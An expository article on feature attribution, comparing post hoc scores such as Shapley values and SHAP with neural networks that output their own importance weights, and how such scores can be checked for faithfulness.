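# Neural networks that output their own feature importance, and how to check the scores

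## What an importance score claims

Feature attribution is the study of how much each part of an input mattered to a machine-learning model's prediction. These parts are called features, and they can be the columns in a table of patient records, the pixels of an image, or the words of a film review. An importance score is a numerical estimate of how much a feature mattered. Researchers usually compute these scores after a model is trained, by probing it from outside. Some neural networks instead output the scores themselves, either alongside the prediction or as a step in computing it.

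Local scores concern a single input, such as how much one patient's blood pressure raised that patient's predicted risk. Global scores concern a whole dataset, such as how much the model relies on blood pressure across all patients. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) makes the same distinction. A feature can rank high on one scale and low on the other. For example, a drug allergy that one patient in a thousand has may determine that patient's prediction but matter little over the dataset. Averaging local scores does not reliably produce global ones. For a linear model, a standard local score is the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average, so every feature's scores average to zero over the dataset, however large its weight. One solution is to average the absolute values of the scores. Another is to score how much each feature reduces the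 model's error, as *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) does.

### Scores from outside and scores from the network itself

Post hoc methods explain a model after it has been trained. Many of them hide some features, run the model again and measure how the output changes. Covert and colleagues fitted 26 existing methods into this pattern. Hiding one feature at a time takes one extra run per feature, but several popular definitions of importance involve every possible subset of the features, and a table with 20 columns has just over a million subsets. Sampling the subsets reduces the number of runs, but each new input needs its own set of runs.

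Speed is one reason to want a network that outputs scores. Such a network hides features during training, across many examples at once. Afterwards, it explains a new input in a single forward pass (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023, *Don't be fooled*).

The other reason is a hope that the score will be part of the computation, where a post hoc score is at best a reconstruction of it. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, make this case at length. Nobody designed most networks to contain importance scores, they argue, so a post hoc method estimates a quantity that may not exist. Where features are correlated, several different explanations can also fit the model's behaviour equally well. They imagine a cancer detector that relies on an artefact in the scan while the explanation highlights plausible tissue, so that a clinician trusts the prediction for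 the wrong reason. Their alternative is a network that produces a coefficient πᵢ(x) for each feature zᵢ and then simply adds up the products:

ŷ = a + Σᵢ πᵢ(x) · zᵢ

Here ŷ is the prediction and a is a constant. The coefficients serve as the scores, and the prediction cannot come about without them.

A network that learns to imitate post hoc scores is fast, but its outputs play no part in the prediction they explain. Even a score that is used to compute the prediction can be uninformative. Lobet and Chiaromonte trained one version of their network with a crude final stage for producing the coefficients, on synthetic images where they knew which pixels mattered. It classified the images accurately, but its scores picked out the relevant pixels at close to chance level. They attribute this to the early layers, which had already computed the class, so that the coefficients only passed the result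 on to the sum.

A common design uses two networks. The selector takes the whole input and chooses which features to reveal, and the predictor predicts the label from those features alone. The selection is a mask, a list of ones and zeros with one entry per feature. In an example from *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024), the input is (a, b, c), and the mask (0, 1, 1) hides a and reveals b and c. Hidden features need a placeholder that the predictor can distinguish from real values, since a zero on a lab test may be a real result. Choosing a cut-off, such as the top five percent, turns graded scores into a mask. The positions of the ones matter as well as the values they reveal, since 110 means something different as a heart rate than as a temperature in Fahrenheit. This makes encoding possible, where the choice of features carries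 information about the label beyond what their values provide.

### One model, several right answers

Suppose a model outputs the larger of its two inputs, f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂). If both inputs equal 1, the output is 1. How much did each input matter?

The answer depends on what value the model receives when a feature is absent. This value is called the baseline, and here it can be 0. Let v(S) be the output when the features in the set S keep their values and the rest are set to the baseline. The four possible cases are v(∅) = 0, v({1}) = 1, v({2}) = 1, and v({1, 2}) = 1. Together they fully describe how the model's output depends on which of the two features are present. Definitions of importance differ in how they reduce these four numbers to one score per feature.

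The most obvious definition is to remove one feature and record the drop in output. Removing x₁ leaves x₂ = 1 and the output stays at 1, so x₁ scores 0. By the same reasoning, x₂ scores 0, even though removing both would reduce the output to 0. Another definition is to start from the baseline, add one feature and record the rise in output. Each feature then scores 1, and the scores add up to 2, twice the output they are supposed to account for.

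The Shapley value is a compromise that comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to share out what a group of players earns together. Let the players join one at a time, in random order, and credit each with the rise in earnings at the moment of joining. A player's Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders. For d features the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

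where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. In the example there are two orders. If x₁ joins first it gets credit 1 and x₂ gets 0; if x₂ joins first it is the other way round. Each feature ends up with 1/2, and the two halves add up to the output.

The Shapley value is appealing partly because it is the only rule under which the scores add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal credit, a player who never changes anything gets nothing, and the scores meet two further conditions on how they respond to changes in the game. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) applied a version of this uniqueness result to single predictions, under the name SHAP, and argued that any method that gives different scores must violate a desirable property.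 They also gave a faster way to compute the scores for max functions, with a running time that grows with the square of the number of inputs instead of exponentially.

Selectors usually have a different goal, which is to find a small set of features that is enough to support the prediction. One version of this goal is to find the smallest set S for which v(S) reaches a chosen threshold. If the threshold is 1, x₁ alone and x₂ alone are tied for the smallest set, so two equally good selectors may highlight different features.

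Unlike the max function, the min function outputs the smaller of the two inputs, so with the same input and baseline it gives 1 only when both features are present.

| Definition | Scores for max(x₁, x₂) | Scores for min(x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Add one feature to the baseline | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Smallest sufficient subset | either feature alone | both features |

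In the first case either feature is enough, and in the second both are necessary, yet the Shapley values are identical. Shapley values have the best mathematical justification, but the cruder removal score distinguishes these cases, so it is more useful for finding out whether a single measurement was indispensable. The baseline matters just as much. If absent features took the values (0, 1) instead of (0, 0), the max function would output 1 for all four combinations of present and absent features, and every score in its column would be 0.

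Some critics think Shapley values have a more fundamental problem. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) compares them with a logical notion of relevance, under which a feature is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values, held fixed, guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. An irrelevant feature can have a non-zero Shapley value, and a relevant one can have a value of zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for any number of features from four up, there are true/false functions in which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute Shapley value.

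The max function shows a mild case. Let the input be (1, 0), and let absent features take the values 0 and 1 with equal probability in place of a fixed baseline. Fixing x₁ = 1 guarantees an output of 1, so x₂ is irrelevant. But the average output is 3/4 when both features are unknown, and it drops to 1/2 when we learn that x₂ = 0. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can be revealed gives x₁ a Shapley value of 3/8 and x₂ a value of −1/8. The negative score is correct because x₂ = 0 makes a high output less likely when x₁ is unknown, but it doesn't show which feature guaranteed the output. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* warns that the scores will mislead decision makers. That seems right for those who read a score as a statement about guarantees, but it doesn't follow that the Shapley value fails to measure what it defines.

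Sarpong and Commey (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods: "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". They add that asking which of two methods is correct usually means asking which assumptions one prefers. The disagreements are large in practice. They cite a study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean the same ranking).

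The scores a network outputs can therefore be called accurate only under a stated definition of importance. A network that had learned removal scores perfectly would output 0 and 0 for the max function, and an evaluator who compared its scores with Shapley values would mark both wrong.

### Explaining the data or explaining the model

Redundant features in a real dataset cause a further confusion. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, illustrate it with a table that has two columns of zeros and ones. The columns are identical in every row, and each value appears half the time. The model, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, outputs the first column and never uses the second.

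The two columns predict the label equally well because they contain the same information, but this model uses only the first. A score that correctly describes which features predict the label will therefore look wrong to someone who wants to know which features the model uses, and vice versa.

The Shapley value leaves the matter open because it is computed from v, which depends on how one fills in an absent feature. The conditional version draws the absent feature from its distribution given the known ones. When only x₂ = 1 is known, x₁ must also be 1 because the two columns are always equal, so the expected output is 1. The marginal version ignores this link and draws x₁ from its overall distribution, so the expected output is 1/2. For the row (1, 1), the conditional version gives each column a score of 1/4, while the marginal version gives the first column 1/2 and the second 0.

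Janzing and colleagues argue that only the marginal version describes the model. They reason that the inputs cause the output, so finding out what one input does requires changing it and leaving the others alone, as in any experiment. They were replying to Lundberg and Lee, who defined SHAP with conditional expectations and then computed marginal ones as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues think SHAP should have been defined with marginal expectations, and that people who tried to improve the software by estimating the conditional ones more closely were making it worse.

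The marginal version also has a drawback. To score the row (1, 1), it runs the model on the pair (0, 1), which never occurs in the data. This is harmless when the model is f = x₁, but a neural network has not been trained on such inputs, so its output there could be almost anything.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither version is right in general and that the choice depends on the use. They used health-survey records of 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, and deliberately left out body mass index. Marginal Shapley values gave body mass index no credit, while conditional ones gave it some because it is correlated with features the model uses. The conditional result is false as a description of the model, but it could be useful to an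 auditor who wants to know whether a model depends on a protected attribute through features correlated with it.

Chen and colleagues describe two applications, one where marginal scores worked better and one where conditional scores did. In the first, rejected loan applicants want to know what to change. The researchers trained a model of loan default, ranked each applicant's features by score, and set the top-ranked ones to their average values one after another. The predicted odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. In the second, a biologist wants to know which genes drive the response to a cancer drug and has no interest in the particular model. The researchers took real measurements of 1,000 genes, simulated a drug response from 40 of them plus noise, and fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group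 and drop the rest. The conditional scores recovered more of the 40 true genes because they spread credit to genes that the model had dropped.

The loan result was almost guaranteed. For a linear model, a feature's marginal Shapley value is its weight times its distance from the average, and setting the feature to its average changes the output by exactly this amount. The gene experiment is stronger evidence because it checks the scores against an answer that doesn't depend on either scoring rule, though it covers only one simulated response and one kind of model.

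Measuring importance by predictive power does not remove the ambiguity either. Covert and colleagues distinguish between how much predictive power a given model gets from a set of features and how much the best possible model could get. This differs slightly from the distinction between model and data, because they fill in missing features conditionally, so a feature can receive importance even if the model never uses it. They also point out a failure at the level of whole datasets that resembles the one with the max function. If one retrains a model without a feature and records the loss in performance, two perfectly correlated features both appear unimportant, however well they predict, because the model can use either one in place of the other.

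What a selector's mask means depends on the selector's training target. Puli and colleagues treat explanations as subsets of the input that predict the label, so their explanations describe the data. By that standard, a selector that always shows the second of the two identical columns is as good as one that always shows the first. If the selector is meant to explain an existing model that reads only the first column, always showing the second is wrong. A reader can't tell from the mask alone whether the selector was meant to explain the data or a model.

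### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish between faithful and plausible explanations of a model. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model actually reached its prediction, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful at all. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations will learn to write ones that sound right, even if they have no connection to how the model being explained works. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome, because an odd-looking one would at least put the judge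 on guard.

It follows that asking people whether an explanation looks good cannot test its faithfulness. Less obviously, neither can checking whether it helps them. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, yet every highlight would be false as an account of what the model used. They also rule out comparison with labels that people have supplied, because such labels record what the model ought to have used. (The case is different where someone has planted the answer in the model or the data beforehand.)

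Papers use the word "faithfulness" differently. Lobet and Chiaromonte include in it an explanation's "meaningfulness", which is how well it matches annotations such as an expert's outline of the cat in a picture. Jacovi and Goldberg treat agreement with an expert's outline as evidence of plausibility instead. If a model recognised cats by the litter box next to them, a faithful explanation would highlight the litter box and miss the cat.

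Jacovi and Goldberg say that inherent interpretability is a claim that needs proof, and they want networks that produce their own scores to be tested in the same way as post hoc methods. Their example is attention, the weights that many language-processing networks place on words. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on this.

The tests also rest on assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg note that much of the literature assumes two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under that assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same predictions. The assumption fails in the example of the identical columns. A model that reads the first column and a model that reads the second agree on every row of the data, but a faithful method has to give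 them different scores. Another assumption is that different parts of the input contribute independently of each other, which is false for the max function.

Jacovi and Goldberg consider the search for a perfectly faithful explanation method hopeless. Any explanation simplifies the model, so they expect that critics will always be able to find inputs where it fails. They would rather measure degrees of faithfulness for particular tasks or regions of the input space. A method could then be faithful enough for judging the sentiment of film reviews but not for answering questions.

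## Putting importance weights inside the network

### One ranking for the whole dataset

The simplest way to build importance scores into a network is to put an adjustable multiplier, or gate, on each input feature. With gates g₁ to g_d, the network receives gᵢxᵢ in place of xᵢ. Training adjusts the gates along with the network's other parameters, and afterwards the size of gᵢ serves as a global score for feature i. Prediction error alone rarely drives a gate to zero, so designers add a penalty:

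L(θ, g) = (1/N) Σₙ ℓ(f_θ(g ⊙ xₙ), yₙ) + λ Σᵢ |gᵢ|

The first term is the average prediction error ℓ over N training examples, where θ stands for the network's other parameters and ⊙ for multiplication feature by feature. The second term is the sparsity penalty, which grows as gates open. Closing the gate of a useless feature lowers the penalty without changing the error. The gate of a useful feature stops closing at the point where closing it further would raise the error more than it would lower the penalty, and λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the error. The lasso, a standard method for linear regression, puts the same penalty on its coefficients.

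A gate is harder to interpret than a lasso coefficient, because the next layer multiplies the feature again. Take a network with one linear layer, f(x) = W₁g₁x₁ + W₂g₂x₂. Gates of (0.9, 0.1) with weights W = (1, 9) compute 0.9x₁ + 0.9x₂, and so do gates of (0.5, 0.5) with weights (1.8, 1.8). The first version scores x₁ nine times higher than x₂, and the second scores them equally. The sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this, since training can shrink every gate a thousandfold and enlarge the later weights to match. A designer therefore has to restrain the later weights too, for instance by penalising their squares. Features also need a common scale, because a mass recorded in grams needs a gate a thousand times smaller than the same mass in kilograms.

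Wojtas and Chen, in *Feature Importance Ranking for Deep Learning* (2020), describe further problems with penalised weights in deep networks. Finding a good λ takes a lot of computation, gradients can fade before they reach the input layer, and theory justifies treating shrunken weights as importance scores only for linear models. Their method instead searches directly for a good subset of features. The user sets the number of features to keep, s, and the method looks for the mask with s ones that gives the lowest error over the whole dataset. Trying every mask is possible only for small tables. In one of the problems they worked on, there are more than 10²⁷ ways to choose 35 features out of 102.

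Their method uses two networks. The operator predicts the label from a masked input. The other network takes a mask and predicts the operator's average loss under it. Wojtas and Chen call this second network a selector, but it never reads an input, so every example gets the same mask. For a batch of masks m, the two losses are:

L_operator = average over masks and examples of ℓ(x ⊙ m, y)

L_selector = average over masks of ½ [f_S(m) − average over examples of ℓ(x ⊙ m, y)]²

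The operator first trains alone on random masks, until its losses differ reliably from one mask to another. Then the networks take turns. The selector fits the operator's latest losses, and its gradient with respect to each mask entry estimates what that feature contributes. Starting from a mask with ½ in every position, the algorithm keeps the s features with the best gradients. It then swaps the weakest chosen feature for the strongest rejected one for as long as the selector predicts an improvement. The operator next trains on this mask, on random variations of it, on the best mask from the previous round, and on some entirely random masks that keep the search from narrowing too early. When training ends, the gradients at the final mask become the importance scores. (Anyone implementing this should check the sign. The published loss trains the selector to predict error, which a useful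 feature lowers, yet the ranking rule treats large positive gradients as a mark of importance.)

Wojtas and Chen tested the method on three synthetic datasets with ten features each, three or four of them relevant. In one dataset, the class depends on products of the features' signs, so none of the three relevant features carries any information about the class on its own. The method kept every relevant feature in all five rounds of cross-validation and gave the irrelevant ones negative scores. Random forests, which average many decision trees, also found every relevant feature on all three datasets, so these problems do not require the new method. On images of handwritten 3s and 8s, the operator classified 99.31% correctly using 85 of the 784 pixels, compared with 99.27% for a network that used all 784.

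A gradient at the final mask estimates the effect of slightly weakening one feature while the other chosen features stay in place, so redundant features can all score close to zero, as they do under the removal score. The method also takes a lot of computation, as Wojtas and Chen acknowledge. It trains two networks in alternation, and trying several values of s means running it for each.

### ScoresActivation and agreement with SHAP

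Covaci, Galiș and colleagues (2025), in *ScoresActivation*, return to gates and change how they compete. Each feature has a trainable score sᵢ, and its gate is

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

This function, the softmax, makes the gates positive and makes them add up to 1, so one gate can rise only if others fall. In their experiments, the gated features go into a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Their theoretical discussion assumes a sparsity penalty that pushes irrelevant features towards zero, but they give no formula for it, and the training losses they report are ordinary prediction errors. The later layers can still undo the gates, as in the linear example above.

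On four datasets generated from known rules, they compared the learned rankings with SHAP rankings and the correct order. Each ranking in the table lists feature numbers, most important first.

| Dataset | Order taken as correct | ScoresActivation | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own synthetic data | 5, 2, 1, 3, 4 | 5, 2, 1, 3, 4 | 5, 2, 1, 3, 4 |
| Friedman 1 | 4, 1, 2, 5 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1, 4, 2, 3 |
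| Friedman 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 4, 7, 5 | 3, 6, 10, 8 |
| scikit-learn generator | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 8, 9, 3, 5 | 5, 9, 3, 8, 1 |

The only complete match is on the paper's own data, where SHAP matches too. The label in that data depends on whether a weighted sum of five features exceeds a threshold. Covaci and colleagues drew those five features from the range 4 to 10 and the noise features from the range 0 to 1. The gradient that updates a score contains the feature's value as a factor, so features with larger values get larger updates whatever their relevance. The test therefore can't show whether the five features outscore the noise because they are relevant or because their values are larger. It is a better test of the order among the five, which share one range.

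Friedman 2 is a standard regression problem, and the result on it is worse than it looks in the table. The target is √(a² + (bc − 1/(bd))²) plus noise, with a between 0 and 100, b between about 126 and 1,759, c between 0 and 1, and d between 1 and 11. The product bc is usually much larger than a, and 1/(bd) is always below 0.01, so b and c should rank first and d should hardly matter. Covaci and colleagues take a, b, c, d as the correct order and count their method as successful for ranking a first. If the numbering follows the formula, the method's top four features are a, d and two that aren't in the formula, so b and c are both missing. SHAP ranks c first, which fits the formula, but its next three features are also irrelevant.

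Covaci and colleagues cite agreement with SHAP as evidence that their scores are faithful. But two methods can agree and both be inaccurate, because the same quirk in the data can distort both. Their scores and SHAP's agree fully only on the dataset where the relevant features are also the largest.

The gate raised test accuracy on every dataset. After 1,000 passes through the training data, accuracy on the 16-feature version of Covaci and colleagues' own data rose from 75% to 98%. On a diabetes dataset with 151 patients, it rose from 88% to 91%, but only a fifth of the patients were held out for testing, so the difference is about one patient. The scores are parameters of the trained network, so getting them is faster than running SHAP. It is unclear how much faster, because the paper gives SHAP's running time as 300 seconds in one place and roughly 12 in another.

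Škrlj, Džeroski and colleagues earlier relied on a similar comparison in *Feature Importance Estimation with Self-Attention Networks* (2020). Their gates are softmax(Wx + b), where W is a trained matrix, so they change with the input x. To get a single ranking, they average the gates over the dataset or over the correctly classified examples, or apply the softmax to the diagonal of W, which describes each feature's relation to itself. The top features resembled those from random forests and from two statistical methods that use no predictive model. This suggests that the gates pick out features that predict the label, but it is weaker evidence about how the network uses them, because methods without a model can only describe the data.

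### The attention dispute

Gates that depend on the input are a form of attention. In language-processing networks, attention takes a weighted average of the words' internal representations. Experiments by Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, cast doubt on these weights as explanations. The weights often correlated poorly with gradients and with the effect of removing words. Swapping in very different weights could also leave the prediction almost unchanged.

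Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights one input at a time while freezing the rest of the network, so the alternative weights didn't come from a model anyone could have trained. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained complete networks to match the original predictions with different attention weights. These weights guided a simpler network less well than the original ones did, which suggests that ordinary training does put information into attention. They also argued that an explanation can be legitimate without being the only possible one. On some datasets, however, they found that giving every word equal weight worked about as well, so there was little for attention to explain.

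The two positions are compatible. Trained attention can reflect patterns in the data even though a high weight on a word is poor evidence that the prediction depended on that word. One later response was to train attention to match measured effects.

### Two weightings, one prediction

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) wanted weights that people could interpret like the coefficients of a linear model. Their self-explaining neural network computes

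f(x) = Σᵢ θᵢ(x) hᵢ(x)

The hᵢ(x) are quantities that people are meant to understand. They can be either the raw features or concepts that another part of the network learns. The weights θᵢ(x) depend on the input, and the product θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x) is item i's contribution to the prediction.

This structure guarantees that the contributions add up to the prediction, but it doesn't uniquely determine the weights. Suppose the function to learn is 3·x₂, and let the hᵢ be the raw features. At x = (1, 2), the correct output is 6. Weights of (0, 3) produce it, since 0·1 + 3·2 = 6, and so do weights of (6, 0), since 6·1 + 0·2 = 6. The second set of weights attributes the entire prediction to x₁, even though x₁ has no effect on the function.

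A network can predict perfectly at almost every input and still give the wrong importance weights. If the target is 3x₂, a network that multiplies its inputs (x₁, x₂) by the weights (3x₂/x₁, 0) and adds the results is exactly right wherever x₁ isn't zero, but it puts all the weight on x₁. More data wouldn't correct these explanations, because the predictions are already right.

The difference appears when x₂ changes slightly. By the product rule, the slope of f with respect to x₂ is

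∂f/∂x₂ = θ₂(x) + x₁ · ∂θ₁/∂x₂ + x₂ · ∂θ₂/∂x₂

The first term is the reported weight, and the other two come from changes in the weights. The slope is 3 with either constant weights (0, 3) or weights (3x₂/x₁, 0), but the reported weight is 3 in the first case and 0 in the second. In the second case, x₂ affects the output only through the weight on x₁, so the explanation doesn't show its effect.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore add a gradient penalty to the prediction loss:

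λ ‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀ J_h(x)‖

Here ∇ₓf(x) is the gradient, the list of slopes of f with respect to each feature, and J_h(x) is the matrix of slopes of the hᵢ with respect to the features. When the hᵢ are the raw features, J_h(x) is the identity matrix, so the penalty is λ times the distance between the gradient and the weights. In the example, the gradient is (0, 3). The weights (0, 3) are a distance of 0 from it, and the weights (6, 0) are a distance of √(6² + 3²), or about 6.7.

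The penalty can conflict with accuracy. If f(x) = x² and x is the only feature, the weight must equal x for the prediction to be right, but the slope is 2x. A network can avoid the conflict by also outputting a separate constant for each input. At x = 3, it could then output 6·x − 9, which gives the correct value of 9 and the correct slope of 6. But this makes the explanation harder to interpret, because x contributes 18 to a prediction of 9 and the constant subtracts the other 9.

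Matching the gradient also commits the network to one definition of importance, which is how much the prediction responds to a small change in the input. Suppose a patient's predicted risk rises with a lab value up to a threshold and stays flat beyond it. For a patient far above the threshold, the gradient is zero, even though replacing the lab value with a normal one would lower the prediction. A weight of zero is correct for small changes, but it is misleading if read as an explanation of why the patient is at high risk.

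Learned concepts create another problem, because even an exact weight on a concept explains little if nobody can say what the concept stands for. Lobet and Chiaromonte object that a self-explaining network of this kind combines the outputs of two black boxes, one for the concepts and one for the weights. An ordinary network also ends with a linear combination of learned features, but only the features are opaque.

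### A linear model for every row

Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka, in *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data* (2024), avoid the second black box by weighting the columns of a table directly. A deep network reads a row x and outputs the coefficients w(x) and the constant w₀(x) of a linear model, which then makes the prediction:

f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) xᵢ + w₀(x)

For classification, each class has its own set of coefficients. The contribution wᵢ(x)xᵢ is the local score, and averaging its absolute value over the dataset gives the global score. All columns have the same mean and variance, so the contributions are comparable.

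The training loss is the prediction error plus λ‖w(x)‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. It has no gradient penalty, and the coefficient penalty is not a substitute for one. In the example at x = (1, 2), the coefficient penalty favours the correct weights, because (0, 3) has a sum of 3 and (6, 0) has a sum of 6. But at x = (2, 1), where the correct output is 3, it favours the wrong weights (1.5, 0), which have a sum of 1.5, over (0, 3), which still has a sum of 3. For a single input and a given output, the sum is always smallest when all the weight is on the feature with the largest absolute value, whether or not the function depends on that feature.

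One network produces the coefficients for every row, and networks tend to learn smooth functions. This may protect the method, because smoothly varying coefficients leave less room for effects that the reported weights don't show. Kadra and colleagues checked this on a toy problem with two half-moon-shaped classes, using the linear model generated for each point to classify that point's neighbours. It classified 84% of them correctly when the neighbours were the 10 nearest points from each class, and 77% when they were the 200 nearest from each class. Each linear model is therefore valid beyond its own point, though far from perfectly.

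Accuracy did not drop much. Kadra and colleagues tested their network on 35 classification datasets with between 690 and 539,383 rows. They found no statistically significant difference between it and either an ordinary network with the same architecture or CatBoost, a strong method based on decision trees. It did significantly better than logistic regression and single decision trees. Producing explanations added almost no computing time. On a census dataset, the network produced them in 0.02 seconds, while SHAP took 565 seconds to explain the ordinary network.

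To test the scores, they used a benchmark with three kinds of synthetic data and compared their network with eight other explanation methods. It tied for first place with Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling. Each had the best score, sometimes shared, in seven of the fifteen comparisons. The total hides a pattern, visible in three of the five metrics:

| Metric (mesomorphic network / Kernel SHAP) | Linear data | Non-linear data | Piecewise data |
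|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, higher is better | 0.987 / 0.981 | 0.621 / 0.970 | 0.841 / 0.990 |
| Correlation with Shapley values, higher is better | 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.741 / 0.999 | 0.875 / 0.999 |
| Infidelity, lower is better | 0.007 / 0.007 | 0.018 / 0.022 | 0.008 / 0.019 |

Faithfulness here is the correlation between the scores and the effect of removing each feature. Infidelity is the error in using the scores to predict how the output responds to changes in the input. On linear data, the network's scores are close to the best possible. On the other data, they are much worse than Kernel SHAP's on the first two metrics but better on the third.

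Part of the gap comes from how the scores are defined. Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values, so its near-perfect correlation with them is expected, while a local coefficient times a feature value isn't a Shapley value when the function is non-linear. The two methods also explained different models, since Kernel SHAP was applied to the ordinary network. Still, the gap between 0.621 and 0.970 on the removal-based metric is a reason not to treat these coefficients as removal effects on strongly non-linear problems.

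Kadra and colleagues also looked at global rankings. On a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms, where smell alone is enough for more than 98.5% accuracy, their network ranked smell first. On the census data, used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, it ranked capital gains first, while SHAP ranked them ninth of the ten features listed. When they removed each method's top five features one at a time, their network's ranking was the only one where each feature's removal lowered accuracy less than the previous feature's.

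### Weights for groups of features

Weights on single features also can't fully capture interactions between features. For example, the product x₁x₂ is 1 when both inputs are 1, but 0 when either input is set to 0. The features' individual contributions, α₁ and α₂, should therefore each be 0, but their sum should be 1. For any choice of values, the absolute errors in meeting these three conditions add up to at least 1. A single contribution of 1 for the pair, counted only when both features are present, has no error.

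*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem based on this observation. The insertion error for a set of features is the difference between the effect of inserting that set into a blank input and the sum of the contributions that belong to it. For a function made of two overlapping products, the paper derives a lower bound on the total insertion error of any method that assigns one contribution to each feature. In the paper's calculations, this bound grows exponentially with the number of features. If contributions can belong to groups of features, a polynomial with m terms needs at most m groups to reach zero error.

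You et al. conclude that networks with one weight per feature can't perform well on data where features are strongly correlated or interact. The theorem doesn't quite support this, and is better read as a limit on what such weights can explain. Insertion error measures whether the contributions account for every subset of the features, while accuracy depends only on the prediction for the full input. For x₁x₂, contributions of ½ and ½ add up to the correct prediction of 1 but give the wrong value when only one feature is included. The mesomorphic network also has one weight per feature, and it is about as accurate as its black-box counterpart, at least on tabular data.

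Sum-of-Parts converts an existing network into one that weights groups:

f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ(x) · h(gᵢ ⊙ x)

An attention module produces up to 20 masks gᵢ, each keeping the top 20% of the features, such as patches of an image or words of a text. The original network h, with its parameters frozen, makes a separate prediction from each masked input. A second attention module assigns the weights cᵢ and sets many to zero, so only a few groups contribute. Training uses only the final label and doesn't require the groups to be specified in advance.

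The table compares the result with the original network on photographs (ImageNet-S), simulated maps of matter in the universe (CosmoGrid) and questions about short texts (MultiRC). The last row shows a network that sees only the 20% of features with the highest SHAP scores.

| | ImageNet-S, error rate | CosmoGrid, squared error | MultiRC, error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.097 | 0.009 | 0.318 |
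| Sum-of-Parts | 0.267 | 0.025 | 0.366 |
| Top 20% by SHAP | 0.306 | 0.028 | 0.455 |

Sum-of-Parts had the lowest error of the self-explaining methods compared, with one tie on MultiRC. On photographs, it still made nearly three times as many errors as the network it started from. The comparison with SHAP is also uneven, because Sum-of-Parts can combine many groups and the SHAP version gets only one. You et al. report that performance levels off at five groups and that using only two raises the error rate by six percentage points. That would put it at about 0.33, slightly worse than SHAP with its single group.

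The group weights did well in tests that hide or reveal features. When You and colleagues revealed the highest-scoring parts of a photograph first, the probability of the original class recovered faster than with any other method, and it also fell fastest when they deleted those parts first. To check whether the masks alone gave away the class, they trained a network to guess it from the masks. This network was right 0.1% of the time, which is chance level, compared with 13.4% for masks from one gradient-based method.

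A group weight shows how much a group of features contributed, such as a fifth of the image patches, but not which features in the group mattered, because the frozen network that processes each masked image is as opaque as before. Group weights can be enough for questions about types of structure, which don't require a score for each pixel. Working with cosmologists, You and colleagues used the groups to study which structures help predict two properties of the universe. For predicting the average density of matter, regions with little matter received 50.7% of the weight on average and dense clusters received 34.0%.

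### Scores beside the prediction

All of these networks use their scores to compute the prediction. Another design has one branch that outputs the prediction and a second that outputs the explanation, so deleting the second branch would leave every prediction unchanged. Lobet and Chiaromonte argue that scores produced this way are rationalisations, open to the same objections as post hoc scores.

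They set three conditions for what they call an aligned explanation. The scores must be part of the model, a simple operation must turn them directly into the prediction, and the features they apply to must be interpretable. The second condition also excludes some scores that do affect the prediction. They argue that scores are of limited use as explanations if the network transforms them in complicated ways before producing an output. By this standard, a gate in front of a whole transformer, as in ScoresActivation, isn't aligned.

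The argument shows only that the design of a parallel branch doesn't guarantee accurate scores. The branch could still learn to predict the effect of removing each feature very precisely. Alignment doesn't guarantee accuracy in that sense either. The weights (6, 0) for the function 3·x₂ meet all three conditions, since they belong to the model, apply to raw features and add up directly to the prediction, but they give all the credit to x₁, which the function doesn't use. Lobet and Chiaromonte acknowledge that an aligned network could give features random-looking scores without losing predictive accuracy, as their own network with the crude final stage did.

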